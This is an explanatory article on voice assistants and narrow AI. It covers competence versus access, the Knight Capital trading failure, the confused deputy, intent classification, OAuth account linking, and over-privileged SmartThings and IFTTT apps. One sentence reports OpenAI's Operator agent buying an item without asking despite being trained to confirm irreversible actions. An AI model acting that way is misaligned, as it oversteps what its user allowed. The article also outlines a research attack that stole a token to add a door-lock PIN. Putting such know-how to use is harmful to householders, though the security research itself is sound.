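# Voice assistants and other narrow AI systems: what they can do, what they can reach, and whether access limits are enough

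## Two limits on a narrow AI system: what it can do and what it can reach

A voice assistant is software that answers or acts on spoken requests. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini for Home. People use them to set timers, play music and check the weather, and in some homes to control lights, heating and door locks. The assistants of the 2010s were narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a fixed set of tasks. Since 2023 their makers have been rebuilding them around language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce open-ended language.

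What a narrow AI system can bring about depends on its competence and its access. Its competence is which tasks it can perform, and how well. Its access consists of its connected resources, meaning the accounts, apps, data stores and devices that it has both a working interface to and permission to use. An assistant may interpret "pay the gas bill" correctly and still pay nothing, because nobody has connected it to a bank account. The main safety question about these products is whether limits on access will keep protecting people as competence grows, which is hard to state without distinguishing competence from access.

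### Narrow and general AI

Definitions of narrow AI are usually based on the number of tasks a system can perform. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines it as a system that performs a single function at human level or better and cannot adapt to new goals and contexts. It gives Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT as examples, but notes that some people think current models have already passed this level. ChatGPT fits the definition poorly, because drafting letters, writing code and translating Portuguese are not a single function in any ordinary sense. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar objection, arguing that the word "domain" becomes meaningless if "language" counts as one domain. It proposes measuring narrowness by how often people must step in to adapt a system to each new use. Most large language models are still narrow by that measure.

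At the other end of the scale is "artificial general intelligence", a term that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain and could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later authors wanted a definition they could test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a proposal to set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On one test across ten cognitive domains, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*.

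Scores like these suggest that generality is a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, accordingly propose five levels of it. A system at the first level masters one task, such as a single game; at the second, a family of closely related tasks; at the third, several domains that call on different abilities; at the fourth, most human cognitive domains; and at the fifth, all of them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an earlier one that had only two values for breadth, narrow and general. A voice assistant of the 2010s is hard to place on either scale because it handled many unrelated tasks, but each through a routine that programmers had written beforehand. It was narrow in the sense that matters here, because its tasks formed a fixed list that someone could have read in full.

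Many specialised systems now in use produce outputs that can be described in one sentence. An image classifier takes a picture and returns labels from a fixed list, each with a score. It cannot hold a conversation about the picture. A protein-structure predictor takes a sequence of amino acids and returns estimated positions for the atoms of the folded molecule, but it cannot make or test the protein. A driving system turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as preparing a tax return. Only the driving system's output moves anything directly. However, an engineer could connect an image classifier to a car-park barrier. Its labels would then have a physical effect, even though the classifier would be no better at recognising cars.

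### Competence and access vary independently

The barrier example separates two quantities that everyday talk about "powerful AI" runs together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score them on different scales. Generality is the range of tasks. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it, and it depends on how much control the system has there and on how consequential the place is. A simulated environment counts for least. One where the system acts only through people counts for more, and the physical world counts for most. The resulting scale runs from 0 to 5, and their scores for four real systems do not rise together:

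| System | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |

The car has a narrower range than either language model and a larger direct effect on the world than both.

A chess engine is the simplest case. It can play better than any human, but it only outputs moves, so it can't affect anything outside the game unless someone connects it to something else. A chatbot without tools is competent at far more tasks, but its access is nearly as limited. It can explain how to cancel a flight, but a person has to cancel it. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for efficacy rather than 0 because people do act on what they read.

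An automated trading program has the opposite combination. It may do only one thing, but it has direct access to stock exchanges and its owner's capital. An agent, which is a language model that plans and carries out several steps with tools, can have both broad abilities and broad access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a small accident with OpenAI's agent Operator. A user told it only to find the cheapest option, but it made the purchase without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before doing anything irreversible. A chatbot that misread the same request would only have produced unwanted text.

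The two limits are not fully separate, because some resources also add competence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a database can supply information missing from a model's training, while an outside service can carry out an operation that the model could otherwise only describe. Neither addition changes the model itself. Burnell and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test the whole system, including its tools, though they admit this is odd, like deciding that a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system seems right for judging what might go wrong in a house or a bank, but it still helps to know whether a given danger comes from the model or from the resources it can reach, since the remedies differ.

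### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The clearest evidence that narrowness alone does not make a system safe comes from a program that few people would call AI. The program was SMARS, an order router at Knight Capital, a Jersey City broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. SMARS took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until they had filled it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a regulatory order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened next.

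In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of SMARS, but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, which reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth. Without a working counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that the market had already filled.

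The fault ran for about 45 minutes. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions, and it lost more than $460 million on them. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

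The router stayed within the access that Knight had given it, and no intruder was involved. Knight had controls at several points before orders reached SMARS, but nothing after it compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The account where the stray shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automated e-mails mentioning Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to those as well.

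Engineers use "access control" to mean the rules that decide which requests to a resource go through, and the software that applies those rules. The enforcement layer is the software or hardware, outside the system being limited, that checks each request against the rules. Knight's enforcement layer was in the wrong place, upstream of the component that broke. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and quoted its official Daniel Hawke, who said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Those questions don't depend on how clever the component is, so they apply to a language model as well as they did to SMARS.

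### What it takes to unlock a front door

The same analysis works at the scale of a house. Suppose that someone says "unlock the front door" and that the assistant interprets the words correctly. Competence has then done its part, and the bolt has not moved. Five further things must exist:

| What must exist | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A motorised lock | Only a key or a hand can turn the bolt |
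| A network link to the lock | The command never arrives |
| An interface, meaning a defined "unlock" command that outside software can send | The assistant has no command that the lock can process |
| A linked account, which tells the assistant's servers which lock belongs to this household | The assistant has no particular lock to address |
| A permission to unlock by voice | The enforcement layer refuses the request |

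All five must hold at once, so removing any one stops the action. A better language model, for example, does not let the assistant turn a lock that has no motor. Permission can also cover some actions and not others. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. An owner can likewise let the assistant lock the door and report whether it is locked, but not unlock anything.

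The five conditions are not equally reliable as limits, however. A missing motor is a physical barrier, while a missing permission is only a software setting, which the owner may change or faulty software may fail to check. A condition can also be met for unrelated reasons. A family that buys a motorised lock so that the dog walker can get in has also met the first condition for the assistant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that access can change after deployment, so the initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of later limits.

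### Why access is restricted

Often an assistant can't reach something because it has no interface the assistant could use. This is true of most objects in a house and many older business systems. The limit is effective while it lasts, but nobody designed it as protection, and nobody needs permission to remove it.

Where an interface exists, the usual reason to restrict it is to limit damage. An assistant that mishears a request can affect only what it can reach, and an intruder who takes control of the assistant starts with only the same access.

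Privacy is another reason, and here reading matters as much as acting. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, any system that only observes scores zero. That is reasonable for causal power but a poor guide to privacy, because an assistant that can only read a mailbox can still reveal its contents to the wrong person. Saltzer and Schroeder treat the unauthorised release of information as a separate violation from tampering with it. The law also requires some limits. European data-protection law requires organisations to keep personal data to what their purpose needs, and the SEC rule that Knight broke requires brokers with market access to maintain controls on that access.

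Companies also restrict access to their platforms. A phone maker can let its own assistant read messages aloud but refuse a competitor's assistant the same function, citing security. The security concern may be valid, but the refusal may also be profitable, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason decided it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard rule for how much access to give a program is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set down in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job requires. A weather add-on for a voice assistant needs to know the town but doesn't need the contact list, and if it never has the list, no bug in it can leak it. The principle limits the harm from accidents and shortens the list of programs that an investigator must examine after something goes wrong. Saltzer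 and Schroeder also held that a program should have no access until someone grants it, because people soon complain about a mistaken refusal, whereas a mistaken permission may go unnoticed in normal use.

Least privilege alone would not have stopped Knight's orders. SMARS's job was to send orders to exchanges, so a rule about kinds of access would have allowed them. Knight also needed a limit on how much SMARS could send, and an enforcement layer able to apply it.

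A second gap concerns the person on whose behalf a program acts. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that directory, and let it overwrite the billing records.

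Every check in this story worked as its programmers had designed it to. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to indicate which one a given request relied on. Security engineers now use his term "confused deputy" for any program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable digital tickets that each identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a ticket for the billing file, which the customer did not have.

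A voice assistant with permission to unlock a door has the same problem as the compiler. The household grants the permission, but the request comes from whoever is speaking, and a spoken request includes no proof that the speaker is allowed to open the door.

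## Fixed-command assistants, 2011 to 2022: a closed list of requests

Apple introduced Siri in October 2011 as a feature of the iPhone 4S. According to the launch announcement (Apple, 2011), it could make calls, send texts and e-mails, schedule meetings and reminders, take notes, search the internet, find local businesses, give directions, and answer factual questions. Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana followed in 2014.

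Programmers wrote a list in advance of the requests a fixed-command assistant could handle, which engineers call intents, and the software had to work out which one a user wanted. People could phrase the same request in many ways, which made the assistants seem conversational, but there was no code to handle a request outside the list.

### From a spoken request to an action

Several programs processed each request in turn. The first checked for the wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" that users said before a request. It ran on the phone or speaker itself, partly because uploading every sound in a home would have been too invasive.

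Apple has published a description of its "Hey Siri" detector. The microphone takes 16,000 measurements a second, which software converts into frames of about a hundredth of a second. A small neural network processes about twenty frames at a time and estimates the probability of each of roughly twenty speech sounds. A further calculation adds up the scores for the sounds of "Hey Siri" in the right order, and if the total passes a threshold, Siri starts. Lowering the threshold makes the device miss fewer genuine requests but causes more false activations. As a compromise, Apple lowered the threshold for a few seconds after a near miss, since a user who gets no response usually repeats the phrase.

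Amazon used a similar method in its Echo smart speaker. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took control of an Echo's software and recorded what it did. The Echo gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.57 (or 0.43 while music was playing), the Echo turned on its light and began sending audio to Amazon, whose servers checked for the wake word again with a more powerful recogniser. If the second check failed, the servers stopped the upload within a second or two.

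Speech recognition then turned the recording into text. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) divides this into two steps. One model estimates which speech sounds the recording contains, and another picks the most likely sequence of words for those sounds.

The text then went to the classifiers. *A Re-ranker Scheme for Integrating Large Scale NLU models* (Su, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes an Alexa design in which programmers group intents into domains such as music, books or sport. Each domain has three classifiers. The first scores how likely the request is to belong to the domain, and the second scores each of the domain's intents. The third picks out slots, which are the details the intent needs, such as a title or a date. In the paper's example, "play Moana" scores 0.6 in the books domain and 0.7 in the music domain, because "Moana" could be the title of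 a book or an album.

The simplest way to combine the three scores is to treat them as probabilities and add their logarithms:

log P(interpretation) ≈ log P(domain) + log P(intent) + log P(slots)

This gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores. Su and colleagues got better results by learning separate weights for each domain, but the equal-weight version already worked well and is easier to follow. Suppose that someone says "Alexa, set the bedroom to 20 degrees", that the wake word scores 0.81, and that the speech recogniser gets every word right. With invented but plausible scores, the classifiers might produce this:

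| Interpretation | Domain | Intent | Slots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating: set temperature (room = bedroom, temperature = 20) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Lighting: set brightness (room = bedroom, level = 20) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Clock: set timer (length = 20) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The heating interpretation is clearly the most likely, mostly because of the word "degrees". Without it, "set the bedroom to 20" could just as well refer to the lights.

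The winning interpretation becomes a short structured message. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), an account of how Amazon built Alexa's system of add-ons, compares this message to a function call in a computer program, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. Here the call would be something like set_temperature(bedroom, 20). Amazon's servers send the message to the service that controls the heating, which must already be linked to the household's thermostat. The service changes the temperature and returns a line of text, such as "The bedroom is set to 20 degrees". Speech-synthesis software converts the text to audio, and the speaker plays it.

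### Requests outside the list

If the same person says "make the bedroom nice for my mother, she feels the cold", a human listener would turn up the heating. The assistant has no intent for making a room nice, and the sentence contains no number for the temperature slot.

If one intent scored well enough, the assistant carried it out, even if the user meant something else. This was a common problem inside skills, the add-ons that gave Alexa more intents. Amazon explained to developers in 2018 that while a skill was active, Alexa would try to match everything the user said to one of that skill's intents, and could therefore respond unexpectedly. Amazon's remedy was a "fallback" intent for requests that fitted nothing else. Developers could use it to play a message about what the skill could do. According to Amazon's Japanese guide to the feature, a probable match triggers the matching intent,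 and a request that is probably outside the skill triggers the fallback. If every score is very low, for instance because of background noise, Alexa may ask the user to try again.

The fallback works only if the classifier can tell that a request is outside the list. Otherwise, the assistant responds as if the user had asked for something on it. Recognising unsupported requests turned out to be much harder than sorting supported ones. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected 23,700 short typed queries. Of these, 22,500 belonged to one of 150 intents, such as transferring money or texting a contact. The other 1,200 were reasonable requests that no intent covered, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The best classifier for supported queries, a neural network called BERT, matched about 96% of them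 to the right intent but recognised only 40% to 59% of the unsupported ones, depending on how the researchers trained it. No system recognised more than 66% of the unsupported queries. DialogFlow, a Google product that companies used to build real assistants, recognised between 14% and 38%.

Amazon reported better results. In *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting* (2018), a classifier choosing among 1,500 Alexa skills wrongly accepted only 3.62% of requests that belonged to none of them. The two results are hard to compare because Larson and colleagues deliberately collected unsupported queries that resembled supported ones, and gave their classifiers at most 250 unsupported queries to learn from. Their test is probably closer to what happens when a user who roughly knows what an assistant does asks for something slightly different.

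### How the list grew

Amazon and Apple lengthened the list in different ways. According to Kumar and colleagues, teams at Amazon wanted voice features faster than the company's language specialists could add them, so Amazon built tools that let programmers define intents themselves. It later opened the tools to outside companies. A developer making a horoscope skill would write an intent called GetHoroscope, give it slots for the star sign and the date, supply sample phrases such as "what is the horoscope for {Sign}", and run a web service to produce the answers. By November 2017 Alexa had more than 25,000 skills, and developers were adding hundreds each week.

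In June 2016, Apple announced SiriKit, a set of tools for connecting apps to Siri (Apple, 2016). Apple defined the requests, called intents, and an app could only offer to carry them out. MacStories lists seven domains at launch: audio and video calls, messaging, payments, photos, ride booking, workouts and car controls. An app for identifying birds, for example, would not have fit any of them. SiriKit spared developers the work of interpreting speech, but Smashing Magazine's *Will SiriKit's Intents Fit Your App?* (2018) pointed out that it also limited how they could describe things in their own words.

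SiriKit handled a request in three stages, which Apple's engineers explained in a talk, *Introducing SiriKit* (2016). In their example, a user asks an imaginary payment app to send $85 to "Buttercup". In the first stage, the app checks each slot against its own records. If it finds three people called Buttercup, Siri shows the user their names. In the second, the app checks that the payment is possible, such as whether the user has signed in and has enough money. The app sends the payment only in the third stage. For payments and ride bookings, Siri also asked the user to confirm before the last stage.

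Neither company's approach let an assistant improvise or plan. To plan, a system has to break a goal into steps, choose an action for each, and use the result of one step in the next. The chain described above only took one request, selected one entry, and filled in the slots. Adding skills gave it more entries to select from but no way to combine them. Amazon deliberately kept skills separate so that a badly made one could not disrupt the rest of Alexa. A user inside a skill could not reach Alexa's ordinary functions until the skill ended. Someone who wanted a recipe and then a shopping list of its ingredients needed a programmer to have anticipated that combination. An assistant could hold a short exchange, such as asking "Where do you want to go?" after a request for a taxi, but only to fill an empty slot. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged the limitations of such a simple dialogue system.

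A longer list also made it harder to select the right entry. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested this at Amazon in *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification*. With 20 carefully separated domains, their first-stage classifier picked the right one for about 96% of requests. With 1,500 domains, containing 6,991 intents, it picked the right one for 81%. The correct domain was still among its top five guesses 96% of the time, so they added a second stage that chose among the candidates using further information, such as which skills the user had enabled.

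Many skills could handle some of the same requests. Alexa had more than 50 recipe skills by 2018, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* (2018), and many of them could have answered "how can I bake an apple pie?" Amazon at first made people name the skill, as in "Ask Allrecipes, how can I bake an apple pie?" However, users had no practical way to learn what thousands of skills offered, so they used skills less. The list of requests was still closed in the sense that a programmer had written every entry, but by this stage few people, if any, could have said what was on it.

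### Use and accuracy

The assistants still spread quickly. Coucke and colleagues cite a survey from early 2018 in which nearly 20% of US adults had a smart speaker at home, and Amazon reported in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. Most everyday requests were short and for things like music, timers and the weather. The 1,500 skills in Kim and colleagues' test suggest what else developers thought people would want. Of these, 465 were for entertainment, 399 for information such as travel, 177 for controlling devices and only 39 for shopping. These figures count the skills on offer and don't measure how much people used them.

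The best-known accuracy figures come from Loup Ventures, a venture-capital firm that asked each assistant several hundred questions in five categories. Search Engine Land's *Google Home wins smart speaker IQ test* gives examples such as "Where is the nearest coffee shop?" and "Can you order me more paper towels?" The table shows the share of questions each assistant answered correctly.

| Test | Questions | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa | Cortana |
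|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speakers, early 2018 | 782 | 81% | 52% | 64% | 56% |
| Smart speakers, December 2018 | 800 | 88% | 75% | 73% | 63% |
| Phones, August 2019 | 800 | 93% | 83% | 80% | not tested |

Statista's *Apple's HomePod Is Not as Smart as Its Rivals* gives the number of questions in the first test, and The Loop's *Annual smart speaker IQ test* (2018) gives the scores for both speaker tests. The phone results come from Kaufman's *Google Assistant Wins Top Spot in Loup Ventures IQ Test* (2019) and, for Alexa, from iPhone in Canada's *Google Assistant Tops Loop Ventures Annual Digital Assistant IQ Test for 2019*. The last row does not continue the trend of the first two, because the same assistant could score differently on a phone than on a speaker. In the previous year's phone test, Google Assistant had scored 85.5% and Siri 78.5%. A single firm chose the questions and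 graded the answers, so small differences between assistants mean little.

In the first test, Siri on Apple's HomePod speaker understood 99.4% of the questions but answered barely half of them correctly. RAIN News' *Google Assistant tops smart speaker IQ test from Loup Ventures* reported that in December 2018 all four assistants understood at least 99% of the questions, and that nearly every failure to understand involved a proper noun, such as the name of a town. On these questions, at least, the main limit was what the software could do with a request after recognizing the words.

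### Was a closed list predictable?

Designers at the time regarded the closed list as a source of reliability. To recognise requests, Alexa's skills combined fixed rules, built from the developer's sample phrases, with a statistical model for everything else. Kumar and colleagues wrote that the rules guaranteed coverage of every phrase the developer had specified, which made the experience predictable for developers and customers. Coucke and colleagues similarly argued for small vocabularies, because an assistant that controls lights needs to recognise only sentences about lights and is more accurate on cheap hardware when restricted to them.

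Both arguments are right within limits. A closed list does fix what an assistant can do. An assistant with intents only for lights and music will not send an e-mail, however badly it misinterprets someone. But the guarantee for sample phrases applies only if the software recognizes the words correctly, and users often say something that is not among the samples. When the software mishears the user or the phrase is not a sample, the action that follows is a matter of probability.

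Errors could begin at the wake word, because speakers sometimes activated when nobody had said it. Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped light sensors over their indicator lights to detect when they woke. They then played television series, news broadcasts and recordings of ordinary speech. They replayed the passage around each activation ten times to confirm it, and discarded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word. Thirteen days of English audio produced 100 false activations for "Alexa", 198 for Cortana and 9 for Apple's HomePod. "A lesson" could pass for "Alexa", and "a city" for "Hey Siri". The second check, on the companies' servers, caught nearly all of Cortana's errors but, depending on the wake word, only about half of the others.

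A false activation by itself only sends some audio to a server. It causes an action only if the classifier also matches the words that follow to an intent. But Larson and colleagues' results suggest that classifiers were poor at rejecting input that only resembled a supported request, so this second step was not a strong safeguard against false activations.

Genuine requests could go wrong as well. Coucke and colleagues warn that a speech-recognition error can trigger a different action from the one the user intended. If someone asks for 13 degrees in a spare room and the recogniser outputs "thirty", every later step can still work correctly. The temperature intent gets a high score, the slot contains a valid number, and the heating comes on. The scores in the table for "set the bedroom to 20 degrees" measure how well the transcribed words fit an entry on the list, not whether the person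 said those words.

Small error rates also add up over the chain. Kim and colleagues used intent classifiers that were 98% accurate and slot classifiers that were 96% accurate. If errors were independent, combining these with the 96% accuracy for choosing among 20 domains would mean about 90% of requests were handled correctly. With the 81% accuracy for 1,500 domains, the figure would be about 77%. This rough calculation leaves out speech-recognition errors and the improvement from the second stage, but it shows how an assistant made of accurate parts could still be wrong several times a day.

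Apple's yes-or-no question before a payment gave users a chance to stop a misinterpreted request that would cost them money, although it did not make the interpretation more accurate.

### A dangerous answer from the web, December 2021

Web search differed from the other requests on the list because the list did not limit the content of the reply. An intent such as "set temperature" led to an action that a programmer had chosen, but a web search could return anything that someone had put online.

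In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl in the United States asked her family's Echo for a challenge. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* quotes the full reply, which began "Here's something I found on the web" and named the site it came from. The reply told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, a stunt that had circulated on TikTok the year before and can cause electric shocks and fires. Deseret News (2021) reported that the girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and shouted "No, Alexa, no!" Livdahl added that her daughter said she was too smart to do such a thing.

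Every step had worked. The Echo woke when it should have, recognised a request for a challenge and found a page that described one. The page was very likely a warning, since news sites covered the stunt mostly to discourage it, but the reply included only the instructions.

Limiting the Echo's access to accounts and devices would have made no difference here, because the danger lay in what a child might do after hearing the reply. Amazon could have removed web search, but the assistant would have lost one of its most useful functions. Otherwise, the software needed some way to detect that the text was dangerous and that a child might act on it. The intent and slot method has no step for that, since it checks only whether a reply fits the request.

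Amazon told the BBC that it took "swift action to fix" the error after learning of it, according to Mixmag's *Alexa told 10-year-old to put penny in a plug socket*. The statement did not describe the fix. Blocking that one answer would have been easy, but it would not have blocked dangerous instructions from other pages.

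## How accounts and devices were connected, 2014 to 2022

Unlike a web search, a request involving a lamp, a door lock or a taxi account worked only if the owner had already connected that device or account. The design of the connection determined how much the assistant could reach.

Many smart-home devices of this period received commands from the maker's servers over the internet. Connecting a lamp to Alexa therefore meant connecting two accounts, one at Amazon and one at the lamp's maker. Companies did this with OAuth, a standard for giving one service limited access to a user's account at another. A cruder method, giving Amazon the password for the lamp account, would have let Amazon do everything the owner could, and the owner could have stopped it only by changing the password.

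### Linking an account with OAuth

Amazon's *Account Linking Concepts for Alexa Skills* (2025) explains the process with an imaginary skill called My Lights. The user enables the skill in the Alexa app, and the app opens a login page run by the lighting company. The app's request for that page identifies the skill and usually includes a scope, a label for the kind of access requested, such as viewing a camera or controlling it. The user types the password on the lighting company's page, so Amazon never receives it. The user then approves or refuses the request. Google uses the same method and requires device makers to put a statement on this page such as "By signing in, you are authorizing Google to control your devices."

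If the user approves, the lighting company returns the user to the Alexa app with a short authorization code. Amazon's servers send the code to the lighting company's servers and receive an access token in exchange. A token is a credential that lets one service act on a user's account at another, within stated limits. Using a code first keeps the token off the user's phone, where other software might copy it. OAuth also has a shorter version, which Amazon describes as less secure, that returns the token straight after login.

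When the user later asks Alexa to turn on the lights, Alexa includes the token in its request to the skill. The lighting company's server checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request. Because the check happens on the company's server, Alexa cannot exceed the scope, however badly it misinterprets the user.

Access tokens usually expire. When one does, Amazon uses a second credential, the refresh token, to get a new one without asking the user to log in again. The lighting company can revoke both tokens, for instance when the user unlinks the account, without affecting the password or any other linked services. But refresh tokens can keep a link working long after the user has forgotten it. If a company cancels unused refresh tokens, Amazon recommends waiting a year first.

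### Finding the devices and sending a command

A token gives an assistant access to an account, and the device maker's server then supplies a list of the devices in it, with an identifier, a name, a type and a set of functions for each. Google's policies require device makers to report when a user adds, removes or reconfigures a device. They also require accurate types, and Google may remove a space heater that its maker has listed as a dimmable light. Accuracy matters for safety because a check designed for heaters would not apply to a heater listed as a light.

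SmartThings, a Samsung-owned platform for home devices, let outside developers write apps that controlled them. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) describes how the platform found devices for an app. The developer stated in the app's code that it needed, for example, a lock and a switch. When someone installed the app, SmartThings searched the home for devices with those functions and showed the user a list for each. The user gave the app permission to use a lock by picking it from the list.

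The same paper includes part of an app for Logitech's Harmony remote controls, which accepted commands over the internet. In that format, a request to set a bedroom thermostat to 20 degrees would look roughly like this:

```
PUT /devices/bedroom-thermostat
{"command": "setHeatingSetpoint", "arguments": [20]}
```

The first line identifies the device (the real identifiers were long random numbers). The second contains the command and its details, which correspond to the intent and slots from the previous section. The sender also attaches a token. The app looks for the device among those the user has authorised, runs the command, and returns a success code. If it can't find the device, it returns an error.

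The Harmony app ran any command it received, without checking it against a list of the commands it was meant to support. Fernandes and colleagues found 20 apps that handled internet commands this way, and they used a similar app to break into a door lock. They began with a popular Android app for locking and unlocking doors through SmartThings. Its developer had left a secret in the code that, together with a misleading link to the genuine SmartThings login page, let them obtain a victim's token. They then sent the command "setCode", for which the Android app had no button, and the lock added a PIN of their choosing.

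The SmartThings app had become a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. But the attack also depended on the app's permission to set codes, which its developer had never requested.

### Apps with more access than they needed

To find out how common such extra permissions were, Fernandes and colleagues downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 apps in the SmartThings store, along with 132 device handlers, the programs that translate between SmartThings and particular devices. They then checked whether each app could use functions that its code did not use, which would breach least privilege.

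SmartThings grouped functions so broadly that at least 276 apps, or 55%, had access to functions they never used. Locking and unlocking, for example, belonged to a single "capability", so one app that only locked the door automatically also had permission to unlock it. The researchers pointed out that paired commands often differ in risk, since turning an oven on can be dangerous while turning it off is relatively safe.

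SmartThings was also designed to give an app all of a device's capabilities when a user picked that device, including capabilities the app had not requested. This affected 213 apps, or 43%. An app that requested only a door lock's battery level could also open the lock and change its codes. Earlier research on Android phones had found excess permissions in about a third of 940 apps and attributed many of them to developers' confusion, but on SmartThings even a careful developer often had no way to request less access.

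These figures count unused access and don't show that any app misused it. To demonstrate how one could, the researchers wrote a battery monitor that requested only the battery capability. Whenever someone set a new door code, the lock's handler sent the code, unencrypted, to every app with any access to the lock, and the battery monitor forwarded it by text message. The researchers also surveyed 22 SmartThings users. More than 70% said they would be interested in a battery monitor and would give it access to a door lock, but only 14% thought it could steal the codes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a user's approval is a weak safeguard when the approval screen doesn't show what the app will receive.

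SecurityWeek reported that SmartThings had taken steps to fix the flaws but played down the risk. A complete fix was difficult because 68 of the apps already used capabilities they had not requested. One app that gradually brightened the lights in the morning also changed their colour, a capability it had not requested. Removing the excess access would have broken such features.

### Tokens at an automation service

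IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", is a service for writing rules that connect two products, such as "if the smoke alarm goes off, turn off the oven". IFTTT says it has more than 30 million users and works with over 1,000 apps and devices. To run the rules, it must hold tokens for the accounts its users connect. Someone who broke into IFTTT could therefore use the tokens of millions of people, and the damage would depend on what each token allowed.

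*Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) examined 128 services that people could connect. At 122 of them, the user could only accept or refuse the whole request for access. Four let the user choose which data or devices to share, and two let the user choose how long the permission lasted.

The researchers then tested 24 services. They obtained a token for each with the same scope as IFTTT's and used it to call the service's functions, 941 in all, with made-up input. They repeated each call with a deliberately damaged token and compared the two error messages to tell whether the service had refused permission or merely rejected the input. At 18 of the 24 services, the token allowed functions that no IFTTT rule could use, an average of 26 per service. IFTTT's token for Google Drive allowed it to delete files, although IFTTT offered no action that deleted anything. Its token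 for Particle, which makes small programmable circuit boards, allowed it to replace the software on a user's board.

The researchers reported this result as 75% of the services they examined. That figure does not necessarily apply to all 297 services then on IFTTT, because the researchers picked popular services and ones that controlled physical devices, and could test only those with suitable documentation.

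They also designed a replacement in which each token works for one rule. Under the smoke-alarm rule, the oven's server would turn the oven off only if IFTTT presented a signed message proving that the alarm had recently gone off. An intruder with the token could not turn the oven on, or turn it off at any other time. The extra checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule. But every connected service would have had to change its software, mostly to protect its customers from a break-in at another company.

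### A second check for risky actions

A token doesn't identify the person speaking, so for the riskiest requests companies added a check at the moment of the request.

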